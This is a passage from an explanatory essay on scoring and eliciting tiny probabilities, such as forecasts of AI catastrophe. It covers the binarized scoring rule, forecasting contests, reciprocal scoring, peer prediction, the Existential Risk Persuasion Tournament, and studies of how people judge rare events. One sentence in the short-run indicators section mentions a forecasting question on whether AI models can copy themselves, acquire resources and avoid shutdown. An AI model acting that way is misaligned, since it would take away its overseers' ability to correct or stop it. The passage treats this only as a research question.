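| Also a calculator that combined those chances | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Seeing the actual incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. In another group, which learned its chances of winning only from feedback after each round, the rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

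With full information, most false reports on chances other than 50% were too close to 50%. Danz and colleagues illustrate the appeal with someone who believes an outcome has a 99% chance and considers reporting 89%. Doing so raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the unlikely outcome occurs, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if the likely one does. The overall chance of winning falls by 1 percentage point. Several participants wrote that they stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Consistent with the theory of the binarized rule, measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported, but people still hedged.

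Danz and colleagues separated the incentives from the task of stating a belief by showing 162 other people only the pairs of winning chances and letting them choose one. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the red outcome had a 20% chance, 51% chose a pair that corresponded to a report too close to 50%.

This bias can hide real disagreement. In another experiment, participants estimated their chance of coming first in a four-person arithmetic contest. Among people who performed equally well, women's estimates were 15 percentage points below men's when participants didn't see the chances of winning. When they did see them, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. For the same reason, a panel of AI optimists and pessimists could seem to agree more than it does.

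The binarized rule may work no better than asking without payment. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon of this rule, a rival mechanism and unpaid answers. Their results suggest that the paid methods' theoretical advantages do not always produce better data.

### When precision is worth a fraction of a cent

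In the Pittsburgh experiment, a report that was wrong by 10 percentage points lost a participant 8 cents on average, and many accepted that loss. Someone who believes 1 in 10,000 but reports 1 in 100 loses only 0.08 cents of an $8 prize on average, while their chance of winning if the event happens rises from 0.02% to 2%. If people hedge near zero as they did at 20%, an organiser who displays these chances invites them to overstate the probability by a factor of a hundred. Danz and colleagues did not test probabilities that small, but money seems unlikely to be what keeps such reports honest.

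If a forecaster believes the probability is 1 in 10,000, no proper scoring rule that pays in chances of winning $1,000 can make reporting it worth over 10 cents more, on average, than reporting zero. Reporting zero can hurt the forecaster only if the event happens, and the most they can then lose is the $1,000 prize.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise questions that give stronger incentives, such as whether a probability is above some cutoff. Suppose a forecaster can choose either $1,000 if the disaster happens or a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. A forecaster who believes the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance gains 90 cents on average by choosing the lottery. Under the binarized rule with the same prize, that forecaster gains 0.08 cents on average by reporting 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. But the choice shows only whether the forecaster's probability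 is above or below 1 in 1,000.

Stronger incentives are possible when someone can later measure the true rate. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) considers new kinds of bank loan, where the data may be too thin to estimate a default rate and regulators will not accept an estimate of zero. An expert names a rate that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the organiser then draws a random threshold. If the threshold is above the named rate, the expert wins a prize when the true rate turns out to be below the threshold. If the threshold is at or below the named rate, the expert has a 50% chance of winning the prize. An honest answer gives the expert the best chance of winning, so it is their best choice whatever their attitude to risk.

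Kiefer draws the threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so it rarely falls among the small probabilities that matter for a rare event. An expert who reports 1 in 1,000 instead of an honest 1 in 10,000 lowers their chance of winning by at most 0.045 percentage points. The proof also holds if the draw is uniform across orders of magnitude. With a range from one in a billion to 1, the same exaggeration could lower the chance of winning by up to 5.6 percentage points. This version would suit forecasts of an AI model's failure rate, if testers can measure it, but not forecasts of a single catastrophe.

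### Why a prize for first place favours extreme reports

Many forecasting contests pay only the top forecasters. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. Status can have the same effect as money. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference.

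A prize for first place can give a forecaster a reason to report dishonestly. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which they consider 20% likely. By reporting more than 90%, the first forecaster would instead win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

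The temptation to report dishonestly is greater with rare events. In a one-year contest, an honest pessimist about AI beats an honest optimist only if there is a disaster, which the pessimist thinks has a 1% chance of happening. If the pessimist instead reported less than the optimist's 1 in 100,000, they would expect a 99% chance of winning. The organiser would then see two experts who seem to dismiss the risk.

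In a large field, the best strategy may be to exaggerate instead. Suppose 200 rivals all say zero and a random draw settles ties. Joining them gives the pessimist about a 0.5% chance of the prize, while claiming a higher probability than anyone else gives a 1% chance.

Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chance of winning. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who structured their answers to "maximize my probability of winning" and considered how many competitors had made similar predictions.

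They also point out that one hidden factor can decide many questions at once. A contestant in 2024 could have assumed a winner of the US presidential election and answered every political question accordingly. This would have given them about an even chance of an outstanding score, whereas an honest forecaster would have hedged every answer. Similarly, when many language models are tested, the top model may rank first because of a confident guess that happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess cannot decide all the results.

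Dividing prize money according to score reduces the problem. Metaculus divides its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score relative to other forecasters, and pays nothing for a negative total. This rule rewards gambling a little. Someone with a total of 0 earns nothing, but an even chance of gaining or losing 10 points gives them an average square of 50, counting a negative total as zero. For someone with a total of 100, the same gamble raises the average square only from 10,000 to 10,100. Metaculus acknowledges a small incentive for people near zero to exaggerate, and considers it safe to ignore in tournaments with many independent questions. But a tournament about rare disasters could have many questions and still leave most entrants close together near zero, where this incentive applies.

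### A truthful contest and its price

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can be strictly truthful if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one.

Their solution is a weighted lottery for the prize. For one question and *n* forecasters, each forecaster's chance of winning is

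(1 + own score − average score of the others) / *n*

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, or another strictly proper score between 0 and 1. The chances always add up to 1. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so the best way to raise their own chance is to report honestly, even if they think that their rivals know more. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would not work, because the total depends on the outcome and would bias the reports.

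However, luck mostly decides who wins. With 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning cannot exceed 2%. In a contest between the pessimist and the optimist, the optimist has a 50.005% chance of the prize after a quiet year, and the pessimist has a 51% chance after a disaster. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no other truthful contest between two forecasters on one question picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

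One proposal for contests with many questions is to hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%, but extremely slowly for rare events. Suppose every event has a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and one forecaster reports this while another reports 1 in 1,000. With the Brier score, the honest forecaster would need about 4 trillion questions for a 95% chance of winning more lotteries than the other. Even the most favourable score between 0 and 1 would require more than 3 million questions, whereas comparing the forecasters by likelihood ratio would require about 11,000.

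This second contest also rewards honest reports only if learning the answer to one question would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Questions about AI catastrophe rarely meet that condition, since one disaster would change most people's estimate of the probability of another. The single weighted lottery can reward honest reports on related questions, but it still chooses the winner largely by chance.

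## How can a forecast be scored if the catastrophe may never be observed?

The payments and contests described so far all need an outcome and a forecaster who is alive to collect the reward. Extinction would remove both the forecaster and the organiser. Even if humanity survives, the reward for a forecast about 2100 comes too late to matter much, because someone who discounts the future by 5% a year values $1,000 in 75 years at about $26 today. Tournament organisers have therefore looked for things they can score sooner, such as how well people predict each other's forecasts or events in the next few years.

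### When only a disaster pays early

A question about a disaster usually closes as soon as the disaster happens, whereas a forecaster who thought it unlikely has to wait until the deadline for the reward. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this gives impatient forecasters a reason to misreport. Let *W* be the average value to the forecaster of a dollar received after a disaster, divided by the value of a dollar received at the deadline if there is none. The forecaster's own impatience then has the same effect as a scorer who counts disasters *W* times as heavily, so the best report for someone who believes *p* is again

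*Wp* / (*Wp* + 1 − *p*)

Hoga and Lehmann's example is a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first game. She can win the series in game two but can lose it only in game three. If each game is a coin flip, her chance of winning the series is 75%. A forecaster who values a payment after game two 10% more than one after game three does best by reporting 76.2%. If the question were whether her opponent will win, the same forecaster would report 23.8% instead of 25%.

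The distortion grows over long periods. Suppose a survivable disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by a deadline 75 years away and is equally likely in every year. At a discount rate of 5%, *W* is about 10, so the best report is about 1%, ten times the true probability. For extinction, *W* is zero because nobody would be alive to collect, so the best report is zero even if extinction also has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

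Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, which awards points as soon as a question closes. They compared 775 questions with a scheduled answer, such as elections, with 798 on which a "yes" could come early but a "no" could not. They used forecasts from 202 people who had answered many questions of both kinds, and weighted the forecasts to balance the topics. For events that happened 30% of the time, the expected forecast was 32.9% on the scheduled questions and 36.4% on the others.

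Impatience may not be the main cause. To move a forecast from 32.9% to 36.4%, an early "yes" would have to count about 17% more than a late "no". The forecasts looked 227 days ahead on average, and at a discount rate of 5% a year, a reward that arrives that much sooner is worth only 3% more. Hoga and Lehmann point out that forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions that asked whether an event would *not* happen. That rules out a habit of giving high answers, but people who overestimate how fast the world changes would show the same pattern. The gap also narrows for unlikely events. For events that happen 10% of the time, Hoga and Lehmann's fitted model gives forecasts of 14.1% and 15.1%, so their data provide little evidence about probabilities near 1 in 1,000.

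Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. Organisers could raise later rewards to offset the discounting, but they would need to know each forecaster's discount rate, and at 5% a year a reward would have to grow 39-fold over 75 years. Correcting the forecasts afterwards would require knowing exactly how people misreport. Dropping the rewards would weaken the incentive for accuracy and still leave reputation at stake. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to pay everyone on one fixed date, whether or not the disaster happens. This restores the incentive for honesty about disasters that the forecaster would survive, but it doesn't shorten the wait and cannot help with extinction.

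### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled group, so the score can arrive within days. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the procedure:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each team researches and discusses the question.
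3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser pays more for a smaller squared distance between that prediction and the other team's actual median.

If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and report what it finds, their best guess at that team's median forecast is their own best guess at the truth. But this is only one possible equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing their answer alone). Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and each is an equilibrium. If everyone knows that at least one person will always do the serious work, and believes that serious work would lead them all to the same answer, only the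 500 million answer remains an equilibrium.

For tiny probabilities, scoring forecasters against another team's median has an advantage over scoring them against outcomes, because the organiser will certainly see the median and the score does not depend on a rare event. If the median is 1 in 10,000 and the penalty is $1,000 times the squared difference, someone who says 1 in 1,000 loses only 0.08 cents. But the organiser could instead charge $100 times the square of the difference in orders of magnitude. A tenfold miss would then cost $100 whether the median was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

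Private knowledge is harder to reward. A forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other team has not seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss useful information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all miss it is 0.5%. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous or adding more teams to discourage friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers.

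### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public ten questions that would resolve on 30 June 2021, about four weeks later. The questions covered Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, oil and share prices, temperatures and earthquakes. After exclusions, there were 1,284 people in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win the prizes only by luck.

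| Group | People | Median error on best estimates | Median error on full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better. On best estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes. When the measure included each person's low and high estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (p = 0.03). Both scored groups were clearly more accurate than the control group.

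This is weaker evidence for questions about extinction than it appears. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the people predicting their forecasts were trying to match something tied to the truth. On a question that nobody can resolve, each team tries only to match the other team's forecast. Also, none of the ten questions concerned a rare event.

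The second study removed that tie. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks predicting US deaths from Covid-19, first with no sudden change of policy and then under 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. A bonus depended on how close forecasts were to the other team's medians. The teams ranked the policies similarly by the number of lives each would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Some of the rankings fit later research. For example, a later European study also rated bans on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But the teams thought the stay-at-home order would save the most lives of any single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

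Their forecasts agreed but were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. A forecaster who foresaw 379,000 deaths but expected the other team's median to be near 280,000 would have earned a larger bonus by writing 280,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they described the differences as small.

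Karger and colleagues argue that nobody should expect a biased answer from people with excellent records. But those records come from questions about ordinary events, such as elections and the economy, so they are little evidence of whether someone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. If every member of a panel privately believes the risk is 1% but expects the others to report 1 in 100,000 because it sounds sober, each will score best by reporting 1 in 100,000 too.

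### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Economists have designed other methods that reward people for reporting their honest opinion when nobody can check it. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, uses each person's report to forecast what another randomly chosen participant will report, and pays that person according to the forecast's score.

Suppose a panel of experts must say whether the evidence they have seen about AI is alarming or reassuring. They all start by thinking that a dangerous world and a safe world are equally likely. In the dangerous world, 60% of experts see alarming evidence, and in the safe world 20% do. An expert who sees alarming evidence gives the dangerous world a 75% chance and thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague also saw alarming evidence. An expert who sees reassuring evidence thinks there is a 33% chance that a colleague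 saw alarming evidence.

The organiser treats a report of "alarming" as a 50% forecast and "reassuring" as a 33% forecast, then charges the expert $1,000 times the Brier score once the colleague has reported. If colleagues are honest, a false report costs an expert an extra (0.50 − 0.33)² × $1,000, or about $28, on average.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes two limits of this approach. The expert's evidence must be informative about the colleague's, and honesty is only one of many equilibria, some of which can pay at least as much. Both limits matter more when almost everyone thinks the risk is near zero. In the second column of this table, alarming evidence is a hundred times rarer, with 0.6% of experts seeing it in the dangerous world and 0.2% in the safe one.

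| | Alarming evidence is common | Alarming evidence is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of hiding alarming evidence, if colleagues are honest | $28 | 0.1 cents |
| Average charge per person if everyone is honest | $233 | $3.98 |
| Charge per person if everyone always says "reassuring" | $111 | 1.6 cents |

The guarantee still holds in the rare case, since a member whose colleagues are honest still does best by being honest, but this incentive is worth only a tenth of a cent. In both cases, members of a panel that always answers "reassuring" earn less than members of an honest panel, but none of them can gain by being the only one to answer differently.

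The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The other part depends on whether the person's answer turns out to be more common than the panel predicted:

score = ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

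This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who has seen alarming evidence expects "alarming" to be more popular than the rest of the panel predicts. In the example with common evidence, if the world is dangerous, 60% say "alarming" and the mean prediction is 42.5%, so "alarming" scores 0.34 and "reassuring" scores −0.34. If the world is safe, "alarming" scores −0.59 and "reassuring" scores 0.24. An expert with alarming evidence therefore expects to score 0.11 with an honest answer and −0.19 with a false one.

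When alarming evidence is rare, this advantage of 0.30 falls only to 0.13, so in theory the truth serum works much better than peer prediction in such cases. But Prelec's proof assumes a very large panel. In a panel of 169 people, an expert with alarming evidence should expect a 45% chance that nobody else reports any. In that case, if the organiser leaves out the expert's own answer, the actual share is zero and the penalty is infinite. If the organiser counts it, the share is at least 1 in 169, or 0.6%, which is above the predicted 0.4%. "Alarming" would then always earn a positive score, so even experts with reassuring evidence would have reason to say it. *Theorist Toolbox* mentions a variant for small groups by Witkowski and Parkes.

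Organisers can avoid near-unanimous answers by offering finer options, such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Both methods still require people to start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. They also reward people for reporting an opinion honestly even if it is wrong, so a panel that shares an error will report it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

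The largest use of reciprocal scoring for catastrophic risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They forecast first alone and then in teams, where they wrote explanations and tried to persuade one another. The recruitment notice, *participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours of work a week.

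Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, explains that reciprocal scoring applied to questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Predicting those groups' forecasts more accurately earned a higher score, and good written explanations could also win prizes. In the two earlier tests, a single number served as both forecast and prediction. Asking for two numbers lets participants state an unpopular belief without losing the prize, but the reciprocal score then doesn't reward them for thinking carefully about their own forecast.

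The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The two groups differed most over AI. The table gives their median forecasts, with separate columns for the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's views. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population below 5,000.

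| Risk from AI | AI experts (about 30) | Super-forecasters (88) | Experts who best predicted others (5) | Superforecasters who best predicted others (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 0.088% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 1.82% |

Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even though there were prizes for persuasion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, remark that this would be puzzling if the participants were methodically weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people cannot continue to disagree if they start from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. The lasting disagreement in the tournament therefore casts doubt on the assumption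 of shared starting beliefs, on which peer prediction and the truth serum depend.

### Why the best predictors of others gave lower risks

People who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If that skill reflects good judgment in general, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with better reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

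Familiarity could also explain the finding. Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Knowing each other's views could raise their scores without making their forecasts about AI more accurate. Familiarity explains less well why the experts in the top fifth at predicting others gave lower risks than other experts, though that fifth contained only five AI experts.

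People may also assume that others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. Whether this habit lowers the scores of worried participants more than those of unworried ones depends on how the organiser measures distance. Suppose one participant puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.01%, another puts it at 10%, and each expects the superforecasters to agree with them. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so the first misses by 0.37 percentage points and the second by 9.6. The first does far better on the squared-distance scale of the two earlier tests. Measured as ratios, the first is off by a factor of 38 and the second by a factor of 26, so the second does slightly better. Under a score based on differences, people with very low estimates can look like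 good judges of opinion simply because the differences between small probabilities are small.

The finding is therefore weak evidence for the lower estimates. A stronger test would compare reciprocal scores with accuracy on events whose outcomes later became known, using a scale on which 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are far apart.

### Short-run indicators

A tournament can also score questions that resolve within a few years and bear on the long-run risk. An ordinary proper scoring rule works for these, and the forecasters will still be around to receive their rewards. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend asking about clusters of early-warning signs that are each closely related to the eventual danger but not to one another. They also recommend pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one, and trusting reciprocal scores only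 where these prove useful, for example by predicting real outcomes.

Good indicators are hard to find. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to produce 75 candidate questions about AI risk, arranged so that the answer to one changes the probabilities of the next. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides began about 25 percentage points apart, and the 22 participants searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would most reduce their disagreement. The institute's research director says in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that both sides expected the best question's answer to close only about one point of that gap.

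One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said a yes would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For their beliefs to be consistent, a no could lower the estimate only to 0.09%. So they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer.

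Scores on indicator questions cannot distinguish between two forecasters who give the same probabilities. In the XPT, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run questions, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Much of their disagreement was about what would follow from events that both sides expected. A scoring rule can reward an honest forecast of whether AI will reach some level of ability by 2030, but it cannot check a forecaster's estimate of how likely extinction would then be.

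Indicators could still show whose judgment is better in general, but so far they have not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the XPT questions that had resolved by 2025 had no significant correlation with estimates of long-run risk. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute can then test whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction.

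## How accurate are people's very small probabilities?

Psychologists, bookmakers, tournament organisers and engineers have compared small probabilities with what later happened. Much of the apparent conflict in their results comes from mixing up two tasks, stating a probability and acting on one. A homeowner may give too high a probability of a flood and still not buy insurance.

### Judging how often people die of rare causes

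*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the classic study of stated frequencies. In one of its experiments, 74 people estimated how many Americans died each year from 40 causes, ranging from smallpox, with no deaths, to disease in general, with 1.7 million. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that 50,000 people a year died in motor accidents, and the other that 1,000 died by electrocution. The table shows the average estimates (geometric means) for six of the causes.

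| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by the group given 50,000 | Estimate by the group given 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Botulism killed about 1 American in 100 million, and the two groups overestimated it by factors of 190 and 44. Both underestimated heart disease by a factor of about 30. The first group switched from overestimating to underestimating at around 800 deaths a year, or 1 in 250,000 people.

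The participants were much better at discrimination than at calibration. The logarithms of their average estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the true figures, so they broadly knew which causes were common and which were rare. But their estimates covered too narrow a range. Excluding smallpox, the true numbers spanned a factor of 1.7 million, while the first group's estimates spanned a factor of about 2,300. The reference number also affected the estimates, as the group that started from 50,000 gave higher ones for 34 of the 41 causes. In a further experiment, telling people about their biases did not enable them to correct the errors.

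Lichtenstein and colleagues also concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes, perhaps because newspaper coverage is skewed the same way. This conclusion has held up less well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original US data together with replications from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's judgments were reliably skewed that way only in the original data. Pachur compared the causes by rank, which cannot show whether people overestimate all the rare causes together, so the reanalysis does not undermine the finding about small frequencies.

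People also tend to overestimate small probabilities when newspaper coverage cannot influence their answers. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985), participants looked at three spinners, each partly black, and judged the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. The true answers were 0.125, 0.016 and 0.002. A combination of events cannot be more likely than its least likely part, but fewer than half the participants consistently followed this rule. Even those who did tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

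Error may partly explain why people overestimate very small probabilities. When the true value lies near the bottom of a scale, a careless or confused answer has far more room to be too high than too low. In one survey, teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6% on average, when the real figure was 0.04%. Some of that gap may come from asking for a percentage, since people sometimes say 50% when they mean they have no idea.

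### Acting on a small probability

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied choices rather than estimates. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, 72% of participants preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to a certain 5 pounds, although the two are worth the same on average. For losses, 83% preferred losing 5 pounds for certain to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both choices make sense for someone who treats 1 in 1,000 as a larger probability, and the same tendency leads people to buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

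The experimenters had told these participants the probability, so they did not misjudge it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues stress in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that a decision weight in prospect theory measures how much an outcome affects a choice, not a belief that anyone could report. The formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 gives a 1% chance of a gain a weight of about 5.5%. At 1 in 10,000, it gives a weight 36 times the probability, but their data included no probabilities below 1%. They had already warned in their 1979 paper that people may either overweight a highly unlikely event or ignore it.

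People who learn the odds from experience tend to give small probabilities too little weight. Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half of them read the probabilities. The others had a button for each gamble and could press both as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per press, before choosing one to play for money. One pair offered a 2.5% chance of 32 points or a 25% chance of 3 points. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the 2.5% chance, compared with 12% of those who pressed the buttons.

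The main reason is that small samples usually miss rare events. The students typically pressed only 15 times in all, about seven times per button. In another problem, 18 of 25 students never saw a prize that came up 10% of the time. With rarer events, even long experience misleads most people. If an AI system fails dangerously once in 10,000 tasks, about 90% of users who have given it 1,000 tasks will have seen no dangerous failure.

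The same person can overestimate the probability of a rare event and still underweight it when making a choice. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009), 24 students chose 100 times between a button that always lost them 3 points and one that lost them 20 points with a probability of 15%. From the 51st round on, they also estimated the chance that the large loss would come next. Their average estimate was 27%, although they had seen the loss in about 16% of rounds. At 27%, the risky button would lose them an average of 5.4 points a round, yet they chose it 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the probability of the loss and chose as if they underweighted it.

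According to *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020), only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. Low insurance rates are poor evidence that people think a disaster unlikely, because people may disregard risks below some threshold of concern. A 1% yearly risk of flooding can fall below that threshold, even though it amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. In six experiments, Chaudhry and colleagues found that giving people the long-run figure made them more willing to pay for protection, and the effect lasted when they made repeated choices and saw the results.

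For the same reason, a company that neglects a safeguard against an AI disaster has not thereby revealed its estimate of the risk.

### Long shots at the racetrack

Racetrack betting odds overstate the chances of long shots, even though bettors have money at stake. Bettors lose far more on long shots than on favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. In *Explaining the Favorite-Long Shot Bias* (2010), Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers examined US horse races from 1992 to 2001. Backing the favourite in every race would have lost about 5.5% of the money staked, and picking horses at random would have lost 23%. Bets on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost 61%.

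A $1 bet at exactly 100 to 1 returns $101 if the horse wins, so an average loss of 61% means that such horses win about 0.39% of the time. For bettors to lose only 23%, the horses would have to win 0.76% of the time. The odds overstate the chances of extreme outsiders by a factor of about two. This error is much smaller than the ones for botulism, but even the longest shots at a racetrack have chances not very far below 1%.

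Economists disagree about the cause. Bettors may know the true chances and enjoy the risk, or they may overestimate small probabilities. Either explanation could produce the same odds on ordinary bets to win, so Snowberg and Wolfers studied compound bets, such as naming the first two horses in order. Even when the two explanations fit the win bets equally well, they predict different prices for compound bets, and the actual prices were closer to those predicted by misperception.

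Other explanations of the bias don't require the average bettor to make mistakes or love risk. Bookmakers may shorten the odds on outsiders to protect themselves against people with inside information, although this cannot directly explain the bias at US tracks, where bettors' own stakes set the odds. Differences of opinion could also produce the bias on their own, because people who overrate an outsider back it, while those who underrate it simply bet on another horse. The bias is not universal, since Kelly Busche and Christopher Hall did not find it in Hong Kong in a 1988 study.

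In a market on catastrophes, prices could also stay too high when the probability is very small. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a disaster happens within a year costs 3 cents. Someone who is sure that there will be no disaster can take the other side, but must tie up 97 cents for a year to earn 3. The return is 3.1%, so if a savings account pays 5%, nobody has a reason to push the price down. A price of 3 cents is then compatible with a probability of 3%, 1% or one in a million.

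### How far down do tournament records reach?

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on early tournaments that collected stated probabilities. Events that political experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. This suggests that experts underestimate the chance of events they dismiss, whereas the students in Oregon overestimated the frequency of rare deaths. Selection explains part of the difference, because the 15% figure covers only forecasts at or near zero, where any overconfidence makes the probability too low.

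Later tournaments found much better forecasters but did little to test them on rare events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that across more than 400 questions in four years, the Good Judgment Project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its rivals'. The organisers had deliberately chosen questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. Forecasts on such questions do fall to 1% or less as a deadline approaches, but a hundred daily forecasts of 1% on one question are still tested against only one outcome. Even if all 400 questions had been about separate events with a true probability of 1%, only about four would have happened.

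Hoga and Lehmann's fitted results suggested that Metaculus forecasters modestly overestimate the probability of events that happen 10% of the time. The site accepts no forecast below 0.1%. Tournament data can therefore provide some evidence about calibration down to a few per cent, but very little below 1%. Nobody has the records to show whether superforecasters' answers of 1 in 10,000 are right to within a factor of ten.

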